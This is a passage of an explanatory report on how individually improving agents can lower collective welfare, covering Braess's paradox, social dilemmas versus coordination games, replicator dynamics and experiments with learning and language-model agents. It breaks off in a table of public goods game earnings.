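# How optimisation can leave a whole population of agents worse off, and why the population may not recover

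## Background: learning agents, stable outcomes and what "worse off" means

When many agents learn at the same time, each adapting to the others, steps that improve each agent's own result can lower the results of all of them. Braess's paradox is a standard example from game theory. Eighteen drivers travel from one origin to one destination by either of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where a driver's delay is 10 times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is always 210. The drivers split nine and nine, and each has a total delay of 300. Then someone builds a link that adds no delay and joins the two narrow stretches into a third route. The first driver to take it has a total delay of 190. Others follow, because the delay on a narrow stretch is never more than 180, while on a wide one it is always 210. Once all eighteen use the link, each has a total delay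 of 360, and a driver who goes back to an old route alone has one of 390.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, ran this game for 40 rounds with 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, an average of 14.8 out of 18 took the link. Among the AI agents, the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how the prompt presented the earlier rounds. Agents given a full transcript of everyone's routes and their own payoffs used the link least. Agents given a short summary of their own routes, and of how much more each choice had cost than the best one available, almost always used it. The agents with the clearest feedback on their own mistakes therefore came closest to the state in which everyone pays 360.

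### Payoffs, equilibria and basins

An agent's payoff is a number that measures how well it does, given its own choice and everyone else's. In the road example, it is the negative of the travel cost. Welfare is the total or average payoff in a population. Optimisation here means any process that moves an agent's behaviour towards a higher payoff for that agent: trial-and-error learning, explicit reasoning, copying whoever does well, or selection, where successful agents multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear.

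A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing its own behaviour alone. Before the link, nine drivers on each route was an equilibrium, since a driver who switched routes would have raised their own total to 310. With the link, the only equilibrium has all eighteen drivers using it. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the agents. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one agent better off. Moving all eighteen drivers back to the old routes would be one, but no driver gains by switching back alone.

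A bad outcome can persist without being an equilibrium. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave populations of 50 GPT agents a routing tip, then added one sentence warning that others might follow it. With the warning, the agents crowded one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, yet any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Incentives therefore can't explain why the agents stayed on that road, so the explanation has to lie in how similar models respond to the same message.

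The outcome a learning population reaches also depends on its starting state. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the learning process leads to it. When a game has two stable equilibria, two populations with identical incentives can reach different ones if they start in different basins.

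### The donation game and the stag hunt

Two small games carry most of the argument. In both tables the row player's payoff comes first.

In the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* uses as the basic model of reciprocity, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With c = 1 and b = 2:

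| Donation game | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, both get 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma by two properties: each individual gets more by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, and everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of its examples, the authorities in Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. Any one car adds a negligible amount to the smog, so each resident does better by driving, but if everyone drives, they all do worse than if they had all left their cars at home. The road with the new link also fits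 the definition.

Dawes's definition concerns external payoffs, but people can care about other things. Many people vote, for example, even though a single ballot almost never decides an election. A game can therefore be a dilemma when measured in money but not when measured by the players' preferences, so it is not paradoxical that some of them cooperate.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and a hare comes within reach of one of them. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use these payoffs:

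| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Here the best choice depends on the others. Suppose an agent meets a random member of a large population, and a share x of that population hunts stag. Hunting stag then pays 3x on average. Hunting hare pays 2x + 1.5(1 − x), which is 1.5 + 0.5x. Stag does better when

3x > 1.5 + 0.5x, that is, when x > 0.6.

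So hunting stag has the higher payoff only if more than 60% of the others do it. If agents drift towards whichever choice currently has the higher payoff, a population that starts above 60% ends with everyone hunting stag, and one that starts below ends with everyone hunting hare. The border between these two basins depends on the payoffs. Here, a lone hare hunter among stag hunters loses 1 (getting 2 instead of 3), and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters loses 1.5 (getting 0 instead of 1.5), so the border is at 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6.

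All-stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives every agent the highest payoff. All-hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium because hare is the safer choice. An agent who thinks the others are equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 1.5 from stag and 1.75 from hare. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin.

### Why the difference matters

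If an outside force put everyone into the better state and then withdrew, the population in the donation game would start to leave it, because each cooperator could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. In the stag hunt the population would stay, because a hunter who switched to hare would lower its payoff from 3 to 2.

In a social dilemma, the better state isn't stable, so a population can keep it only if the incentives change. In the donation game, a fine of more than 1 on every defection would make it stable. Dawes discusses this remedy without much enthusiasm, because rewards and policing use up resources, sometimes more than the cooperation is worth. (In the table above, universal cooperation is worth 1 per player, so enforcement that uses up more than 1 per player leaves everyone worse off than universal defection without enforcement.) In a coordination game such as the stag hunt,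 the better state already has the incentives it needs. Enough agents just need a way to get there together, and a temporary push past 60% would be enough.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, some critics conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for problems of cooperation. They argue that if mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, the problem has no solution, and that the stag hunt better models situations where cooperation is hard but possible. That seems too sweeping, since many real situations do resemble that of the drivers in Eugene. But the critics are right that mistaking one game for the other leads to the wrong remedy.

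Much of the literature on learning agents uses "social dilemma" for both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) counts the stag hunt as a dilemma in which agents defect out of fear that their partner won't cooperate, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they also defect out of greed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses the term the same way. From here on, this report uses "social dilemma" in Dawes's narrower sense, which is more useful for asking whether the better state would last.

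### How repetition turns one game into the other

The boundary between the two games can move, usually because players meet again. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each round has a fixed probability of being followed by another. His one-round payoffs are those of the donation game above with 2 added to every entry, so his result applies directly to that game.

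Each player has only two strategies, which are to always defect or to play "trigger", meaning to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round. If the probability of another round is 0.6 after each round, a pair plays 2.5 rounds on average. Two trigger players each earn 1 per round, or 2.5 in total on average. A defector who meets a trigger player gets 2 in the first round and 0 afterwards, while the trigger player gets −1 in total. Two defectors get 0. The best response to trigger is now trigger (2.5 rather than 2), and the best response to defection is still defection (0 rather than −1), so the game has the structure of a stag hunt.

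The border between the basins is found as before. If w is the probability of another round, trigger does better when the share of trigger players exceeds (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.6 that is two thirds of the population, and at w = 0.9 it is about 11%. At w = 0.5 or below, no share is large enough, and the game remains a social dilemma. Skyrms points out that the prospect of future rounds replaces a problem of incentives with a problem of trust without solving the problem of cooperation, because a player who expects defection will still defect.

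Two strategies are a drastic simplification. Players in a repeated game can condition on the whole history of play, and results known as folk theorems show that, if the game goes on long enough, almost any payoff no worse than what a player could secure alone can arise at some equilibrium. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, point out that equilibrium analysis therefore can't be used to predict which of these outcomes a population will reach, because that depends on how the agents learn. In their simulations, with the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the table above, learners who all adjust at the same speed end up defecting with payoffs near zero, while learners with sufficiently varied speeds reach lasting cooperation.

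### Three questions, and three meanings of "worse off"

"Why is this population doing badly?" can mean at least three things.

1. Why did payoffs fall? In the donation game a player who switches to defection gains 1 and costs the other player 2. Payoffs can fall in a stag hunt as well: a population with 55% stag hunters averages about 1.7, and as its members switch to hare, each for a better payoff, it slides to 1.5.
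2. Why do the agents stay? At an equilibrium the answer is that nobody gains by moving alone. For the agents Ezaki and colleagues studied, the answer must be something else.
3. Why don't they return once the original cause has gone? Sometimes they do. Close the new link and the eighteen drivers go back to paying 300. But suppose a bad season cuts the value of a shared stag from 3 to 1, so that everyone turns to hares. When the stags recover, the share of stag hunters is zero, far below 60%, and hare is still the better choice.

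People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, showing that a state is an equilibrium explains why agents stay in it, but not how they reached it.

"Worse off" needs similar care. The road example makes the point with numbers, if the drivers who don't use the link split evenly between the old routes:

| Drivers on the link | Cost on the link | Cost on an old route | Average cost |
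|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 | 297.8 |
| 10 | 280 | 350 | 311.1 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 360 |

The average cost dips slightly before it climbs, so welfare rises and then falls. This is an example of non-monotone optimisation. The term is unrelated to the "monotone games" in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026), where "monotone" describes a property of the players' payoff gradients.

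With ten drivers on the link, welfare has fallen and the average cost is 311. But not every driver loses, since ten of them pay 280 and are better off than before. The claim "the average agent loses" is ambiguous. If it refers to the mean payoff, then in a population of fixed size it just repeats that welfare has fallen. If it refers to the typical member, it's false here, because a majority has gained. With four drivers on the link, welfare has risen, but fourteen of the eighteen pay more than before. All three claims are true only when more than twelve drivers use the link. With fourteen on it, for instance, those fourteen pay 320 each and the other four pay 370.

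Experiments with AI agents show the same gap. In the mixed groups that Ezaki and colleagues ran with 15 AI agents and 5 people, the AI agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve only one at a time. In the version where the agents formed groups, demand exceeded capacity in about 91% of rounds, yet agents disposed to act on their model's forecast won about 84% of the time. Agents score a point for holding back in an overloaded round, and most of those wins came from holding back. The shared resource can therefore be severely overloaded while many of the agents score well.

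Dawes based his definition on the strongest claim, that everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate, because it requires only that each agent be worse off by its own measure. Adding up gains and losses would mean comparing one person's convenience in driving with another's discomfort in breathing the exhaust, and there may be no good scale for that.

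## When individual improvement lowers everyone's payoff

When an agent changes its behaviour to earn more, its own gain raises welfare, and the effect on everyone else can raise it further or lower it. Welfare falls if the others lose more than the agent gains. A short derivation shows which games have this problem, and why a population can do better for quite a while before the losses outweigh the gains.

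### What a behaviour earns and what it gives

Replicator dynamics are a standard model of a large population whose members meet at random and play a game in pairs. Let xᵢ be the share of agents with behaviour i, fᵢ the average payoff of those agents, and F the average payoff of the whole population. Then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − F).

In the replicator equation, behaviours with above-average payoffs become more common, and those with below-average payoffs become rarer. The equation came from biology, but *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that it also describes agents who copy better-paid agents with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

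The average payoff F is the sum of xᵢfᵢ over all behaviours, so it changes for two reasons. One is that agents move to behaviours that earn more. If payoffs stayed fixed, this would raise F at a rate equal to the sum of xᵢ(fᵢ − F)fᵢ, which is the variance of payoffs across behaviours. A variance is never negative, so this part of the change never lowers F.

The other reason is that the payoffs don't stay fixed, because everyone now meets a different mix of partners. Let gᵢ be the average payoff that members of the population get when they meet an agent with behaviour i. In other words, gᵢ is what behaviour i gives to others. As the shares shift, this changes F at a rate equal to the sum of xᵢ(fᵢ − F)gᵢ, which is the covariance between what a behaviour earns and what it gives. So

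rate of change of F = Var(f) + Cov(f, g).

The covariance is negative if the behaviours that earn the most do so at the expense of other agents. If it is negative enough to outweigh the variance, welfare falls even though every agent who switches does so to something better.

In a partnership game, both players always get the same payoff from an encounter. Each behaviour therefore earns exactly what it gives, so the two terms are equal and F changes at a rate of 2Var(f), which can't be negative. In *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, Schlag (1994) states as a theorem that average payoff strictly rises unless the population is already at rest, and calls this the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

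The name goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher, whose own theorem was narrower. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020), it covers only the change in mean fitness that selection itself produces, and sets that change equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. That corresponds to the variance term alone. Fisher classed other changes as "deterioration of the environment", and each agent's environment includes the other agents. A fall in a population's fitness is therefore consistent with Fisher's theorem, but it contradicts the popular version, which holds that selection always makes a population fitter. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) credits Fisher's contemporary Sewall Wright with noticing this first. *The invariance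 and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that mean fitness is not a reliable measure of progress once payoffs depend on what others do.

In the donation game, the payoffs are about as far from shared as they can be. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns bx − c and a defector earns bx, so defectors are ahead by c. But whoever meets a cooperator gets b more than whoever meets a defector. This gives

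- variance: c²x(1 − x)
- covariance: −bc·x(1 − x)
- sum: −c(b − c)x(1 − x).

Since b is larger than c, the sum is negative whenever both behaviours are present. With c = 1 and b = 2, and 90% cooperators at the start, the variance is 0.09 and the covariance is −0.18, so welfare begins to fall at a rate of 0.09. The equation then gives:

| Time | Share of cooperators | Average payoff | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
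|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.14 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

Switching to defection raises an agent's payoff at every point, yet by time 4 the defectors earn less than the cooperators did at the start. The equation assumes an infinite population, but simulated populations of 200 in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* also approach universal defection when they start with the same 10% of defectors.

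### Nine agents and one fishery

In the donation game, welfare falls from the first switch. When nine agents fish the same waters, welfare can rise before it falls. Agent i puts in effort eᵢ and earns eᵢ(1 − E), where E is the total effort of all nine. (The tutorial *Tragedy of the commons* uses the same payoff with an adjustable capacity.) The factor 1 − E is the catch per unit of effort, which drops as fish get scarcer. The total yield is E(1 − E), which peaks at 0.25 when E is 0.5.

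An agent that adds a little effort earns the current rate of 1 − E on the addition but slightly lowers the rate on its existing effort, so its net gain per unit added is 1 − E − eᵢ. The other eight agents together lose E − eᵢ per unit added, because the lower rate applies to all of their effort. A selfish agent stops adding effort when its own net gain reaches zero. If all nine do this and each makes the same effort e, then 1 − 9e − e = 0, so e = 0.1. Total effort is 0.9 and the yield is 0.09.

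Say the agents begin as poor fishers who can manage an effort of only 0.01 each, and slowly get better:

| Effort of each agent | Total effort | Total yield | Own gain per unit of extra effort | Loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.082 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.202 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.80 |

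Early on, an agent that becomes more skilled benefits itself and does little harm to the others, because they catch so little that there isn't much to take from them. Later, further improvement brings the agent less and takes more from the others. Each agent's earnings peak at 0.028 and then fall to 0.010, barely more than the 0.009 it earned as a beginner.

The late losses have a general cause. An optimiser stops when a further step would gain it nothing, regardless of what others lose. Its gain per step shrinks to zero as it nears that point, so if its last steps do others any steady harm, that harm must come to exceed the gain. The same thing happens in the replicator formula. When one behaviour's payoff advantage over another shrinks to a tenth, the variance shrinks to a hundredth, but the covariance shrinks only to a tenth if the effect on others stays the same.

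Svensson and Connallon give a genetic example in which a population loses all of an initial gain in mean fitness. Type B has constant fitness. Type A is fitter than B when it is rare, but its fitness drops as it becomes common, and it spreads until its advantage is gone. Mean fitness rises until A reaches half of its final share, then falls back to where it was before A appeared.

*Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) uses the term "social pathology" for cases in which agents interact so that local improvements don't improve the system. In one example, ten programs share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between programs uses up 2 units per program, which leaves 80 for useful work, or 8 per program, exactly what each needs. Adding an eleventh program reduces the capacity for useful work to 78. If the programs share this equally, the newcomer gains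 about 7.1 units, and the other ten lose about 9.1 in total.

They argue that designers of such systems rely on a "local improvement assumption", under which an improvement by one or more agents improves the system if the performance of all other agents stays unchanged. Read literally, this can hardly fail when system performance is the sum of the agents' performances. The problem arises when one agent's improvement changes the performance of others. Their three other pathologies (conformity to an inferior standard, arms races, and agents who block a role that someone else would fill better) also depend on agents changing one another's situation, but only some of them involve a fall in welfare. An inferior standard, for instance, may be worse only than an alternative that nobody ever adopted.

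### A new road, and what selfishness can cost

The arithmetic of Braess's paradox is nearly the same as that of the fishery, although the trouble starts with a new option rather than greater skill. The first of the 18 drivers to use the link saves 110, while the nine drivers already on the narrow stretch that this driver joins each lose 10. Their losses total 90, so the first switch is good for the group. The last driver to switch saves only 30, while the other 17 lose a total of 170.

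The drivers saved a total of 1,260 at the moment they switched, but lost a total of 2,340 from one another's switches. Although each driver made a sound decision, together they ended up 1,080 worse off, or 60 each.

*Worst-case Equilibria* raised the question of how bad such losses can get on the internet, whose users and service providers act selfishly without a central authority. The standard measure is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007, *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*). For the 18 drivers, the best possible average delay is about 298, so the price of anarchy is 360/298, or roughly 1.21.

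If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and the delay on every road is a constant plus a multiple of the traffic on it, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however large the network. A two-road example by the economist Arthur Pigou reaches that limit. One road always takes an hour. The other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers on it, so it is never slower, and everyone takes it. The trip then takes everyone an hour, so the second road saves no one any time. If the drivers split evenly between the roads, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

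With other kinds of delay, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large even on two roads, as it can in the prisoner's dilemma. In the fishery, where a single owner would stop at the peak, it is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, and it grows with the number of agents.

Roughgarden and Tardos also describe the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Comparing the two measures helps distinguish a social dilemma from a coordination game. In the stag hunt of the previous section, the worst equilibrium gives half the payoff of the best outcome, but the best outcome is itself an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. In the one-shot donation game, even the best equilibrium gives a payoff of zero. Neither measure shows whether payoffs have declined, because both compare an equilibrium with the optimum and not with the population's starting point.

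### What selfish moves do increase

Many of these games are potential games: they have a potential function, which assigns a number to every state of the population so that the number rises whenever an agent changes its behaviour to its own advantage. If agents make such changes one at a time, the population can never return to an earlier state, because the number has risen since then. In a game with finitely many states, the agents must therefore eventually reach an equilibrium.

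Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in a partnership game, half the average payoff is a potential for the replicator dynamics, so selfish improvement also raises welfare. They also show that a potential always exists when there are only two behaviours. In the donation game it can be −cx, where c is the cost of helping and x is the share of agents who help. This potential rises as agents stop helping, because it includes the costs they save but not the benefits they stop providing.

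The fishery shows how a potential can rise while welfare falls. When agents i and j both fish, each reduces the other's catch by eᵢeⱼ. The total yield subtracts this loss twice, once for each agent, while the potential subtracts it only once but is otherwise the same expression. As the nine agents move from peak yield to their equilibrium, the potential rises from 0.36 to 0.45 and the yield falls from 0.25 to 0.09. On the roads, the drivers' accumulated savings are also a potential, and they reach 1,260 while the total delay increases.

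Evidence that every step benefited the agent who took it, and that the process stabilised, doesn't show that the population did well.

### Enough memory to count the rounds

Greater ability can also lower everyone's payoff without using up a shared resource. Suppose two players play the donation game exactly 100 times and both know it, whereas Skyrms's repeated game had no fixed last round. In round 100 there is no later round to influence, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't win cooperation in round 100, so both defect there too. Players who reason this way back to the first round defect every time and get 0 each, when they could have had 100 each by cooperating throughout.

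Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that this conclusion can fail if the complexity of the players' strategies is limited. Each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and it changes state in response to the other player. Skyrms's trigger strategy needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. In the plainest version of the result, from *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cooperation is an equilibrium if the machines have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

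The number of rounds matters because the only profitable way to exploit trigger here is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 101 instead of 100. A machine needs 100 states to do this, because it has to distinguish round 100 from all the earlier ones. A smaller machine that cooperates for long enough returns to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself and never defects. If a smaller machine does defect, it first does so by round 99, gaining 1 in that round and losing at least 1 afterwards, so it can't come out ahead.

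If only one player gets more memory, it earns 101 and the other earns 98, so either player gains by upgrading alone. But if both players have unlimited memory, the backward argument applies and both get 0.

"Always defect" is an equilibrium at every memory size, so a small memory makes cooperation possible but not certain. Cooperation can also survive more memory than the example suggests. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, if mutual cooperation pays 3 a round and the number of states lies between n^(1/k) and n^k, where n is the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium that pays each player more than 3 − 1/k. For k = 2 and 100 rounds, that would allow machines with up to 10,000 states. Neyman later showed, in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, that cooperation remains possible in long games if just one player's limit on states grows more slowly than exponentially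 with the number of rounds.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the equilibria in which these larger machines cooperate usually depend on a pattern of play so complicated that a machine needs all its capacity to follow it, and that any noise would make the pattern collapse. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) likewise doubts that strategies this complex explain why people cooperate. It also matters that complexity is limited rather than costly. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) reports that in a 1990 model by Banks and Sundaram, where complexity is a cost, the players play the one-round equilibrium in every period. That makes some sense, because a player whose payoff falls with every part it adds to its machine has a reason to drop a threat of punishment that it never has to carry out.

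### Undercutting among near-allies

Individual improvement is safe when agents have identical interests, but it can leave everyone much worse off when their interests differ even slightly. In the game from *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches*, two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named the higher one pays the other £0.02. If both name £1,000,000, one of them can name £999,999.99 instead and end up with £1,000,000.01, leaving the other with £999,999.97. The same one-penny cut is profitable at every level above £0, and the only equilibrium is for both to name £0.

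In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use a two-agent game to show that aligning each AI agent with human goals isn't enough. The agents provide a service together, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people care about the quality of the service. The agents care about it too. Each earns that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that picks the lower number, nothing for the other, and 2 each in a tie. If both pick 7, each earns 9. If one drops to 6, it earns 10 and the other earns 6. Whatever number above 0 one agent picks, the other does best by picking one lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each earns 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would converge to this equilibrium.

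The two games have the same structure. A player who undercuts from a tie gains one unit (a penny or a level of quality), and the other player loses three. Once the other player matches the undercut, both are one unit worse off than they were at the original tie.

Each payoff in the service game is within 4 of the quality people want. With a thousand quality levels instead of eight, a difference of 4 would be trivial, but the agents would still have no other equilibrium. This is because an agent weighs the bonus against one step of quality, not the whole range, and an agent that goes one step below a tie loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. If the full bonus were less than 2, undercutting wouldn't raise an agent's payoff, and the agents would have a coordination game in which every tie, including the one at 7, was an equilibrium. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) makes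 the more general point that a game's only equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for the people whom the agents represent, even if each person controls their agent perfectly and the agents' preferences are as closely aligned as one likes.

Real agents might not go all the way down to nothing. *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* itself recommends naming a million pounds, or a penny less, and stopping there. A player who looks at the whole game may well do so. The equilibrium better describes agents that keep adjusting to each other's latest move, and even they would need a great many one-penny steps to get from a million pounds to nothing.

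### How often to re-optimise

Agents can also choose how much to optimise, and that choice can itself contribute to lower payoffs for everyone. *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria* (Joshi, Parker and Bedau, 2002) studies this choice in the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, a simulation in which 25 traders divide their money between a risky stock and a safe asset. Each trader has 100 rules for forecasting the price. At regular intervals, a genetic algorithm replaces the weakest 12% of a trader's rules with variations on the successful ones. The paper treats the length of that interval as the trader's strategy.

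To find the best reply, they gave all traders but one the same interval between rule revisions and varied the interval of the remaining trader. They tested six background intervals between 5 and 5,000 time steps, with about a dozen intervals for the single trader against each, and ran each combination about half a dozen times. The single trader did best by revising less often than the others when they revised more often than every 100 steps, and more often than the others when they revised less often than that. The best reply was to use the same interval as everyone else only when that interval was 100 steps.

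They then gave all 25 traders the same interval and ran the market 30 times at each of twelve settings, for 300,000 steps per run. Traders accumulated significantly more wealth with intervals of 1,000 to 10,000 steps than with intervals of 10 to 100, a range that includes the equilibrium. They propose that frequent revision favours rules based on recent price trends. When enough traders expect a rise and buy, the price rises, then falls back towards the stock's underlying value. These swings make everyone's forecasts less accurate.

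Joshi and colleagues compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma and call frequent revision a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Their results don't support that, since the best interval depends on the others' intervals. The market is more like the fishery, where an agent surrounded by heavy fishing would do well to fish less. The traders also never chose their intervals, which stayed fixed throughout each run. So the experiment shows that no trader could gain by being the only one to leave the worse state, but not that adapting traders would reach that state. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they don't yet know how far the result depends on the model's settings.

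People who deploy AI agents face the same kind of choice. *AI Mediators* (2025) models it as a game in which each player picks an agent, including its language model, prompts and training settings, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices.

### When improvement is safe

Welfare can't fall under replicator dynamics if agents who meet always get the same payoff as each other. This result depends on the population changing gradually. For example, two people who meet in a corridor both want to get past, but if both step aside at once, they may block each other again.

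Payoffs do not have to be identical to keep welfare from falling. With two behaviours, the formula shows that a switch lowers welfare exactly when the spreading behaviour gives others less than the one it replaces and this shortfall is larger than its advantage in earnings. The same switch can therefore lower welfare at one time and not at another. In the stag hunt, as the population slides from 55% stag hunters to none, welfare drops to a low of 1.4 when 20% still hunt stag. After that, there are few stag hunters left to let down, and the remaining switches bring welfare back up to 1.5.

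A designer can also prevent harm by stopping agents from affecting one another at all. But that rules out helpful interactions too, and as Jensen and Lesser point out, those are the reason for having many agents. Another remedy they mention is to make agents pay for the losses they cause others, for instance through pollution taxes or licence fees. In the fishery, a charge of 0.44 per unit of effort would make the nine agents stop at the peak. But after paying the charge, each would keep about 0.003, less than the 0.010 it earned by overfishing, unless the designer gave the revenue back.

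## Experiments with AI agents that learn, reason or are selected

In the previous section's fishery, agents become more skilled by assumption. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, let agents learn the skill by trial and error. Twelve agents move around a simulated field and collect apples. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends and the field resets. Each agent can also fire a beam that takes another agent out of the game for 25 time steps. Firing it earns no reward and takes a little time away from harvesting. Each agent learns only from its own rewards, using a deep Q-network, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

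At first the agents wander at random and pick up whatever apples they run into, which already brings the group close to the highest total it will ever reach. Over roughly 900 episodes they learn to head for the densest patches and to leave the beam alone, because it does nothing for them. The total then collapses because the agents have become so good at harvesting that the field is empty about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collect less than half as many apples as they did when they moved at random.

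From about episode 1500 the total climbs again, and it ends slightly above its original level. Once apples were scarce, an agent that used the beam to remove a rival could take the apples that the rival would have taken, so the agents fired more often. The apples then lasted through the whole episode because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time, not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. When the researchers gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than the others did.

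This population fell into a worse state and then got out of it, although the rules never changed. It got out partly because the fall had made a previously useless action profitable, and partly because the field was full again at the start of every episode. The agents kept what they had learned from earlier episodes but, unlike the users of a real fishery, never had to wait for a depleted stock to recover.

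An agent alone on a smaller map learned to harvest almost optimally, so these learners could discover sustainable harvesting when nobody else could take what they left. It is less clear whether every agent lost during the collapse, because the curves show group averages. The total fell by more than half, so an agent could have harvested as much as it did at the start, when it acted randomly, only if its share more than doubled.

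*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) summarises reinforcement-learning studies of such commons as confirming that groups of self-interested learners exhaust the resource unless they have a further mechanism, such as punishment or reputation. This supports the finding of a collapse and the need for something like the beam, but it does not independently replicate the rise, fall and recovery.

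### Reasoning models in public goods games

Unlike these learners, language models start with strategies acquired in training. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether explicit reasoning makes them less cooperative. Its main game is a public goods game, which extends the donation game to a group. Each of four players either keeps an endowment or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all four players, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 and gives the other three 0.5 each.

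GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot games. When Li and Shirado had it work through the decision in 15 steps, it contributed in only 33% of games. This comparison usefully keeps the underlying model the same, but the steps may have steered the answer. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one published example the last step includes an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Contributions dropped from 96 in 100 games with GPT-4o to 20 with OpenAI's o1, from 100 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2 with its "Thinking" version, and from 23 with DeepSeek-V3 to 0 with DeepSeek-R1. Turning on extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced contributions only slightly, from 99 to 93.

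In a repeated version, groups of four agents played ten rounds but weren't told how many there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. Since the members of each of these groups were copies of one model in identical roles, every member's expected score was lower in an all-o1 group. In mixed groups, however, o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group.

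Does that make the choice of a model a social dilemma in its own right? For the one-shot game it does. If each player starts with 1 and contributes as often as its model did in the one-shot tests, the expected earnings are:

| Group | Each GPT-4o agent earns | Each o1 agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 1.96 | – |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 1.58 | 2.34 |
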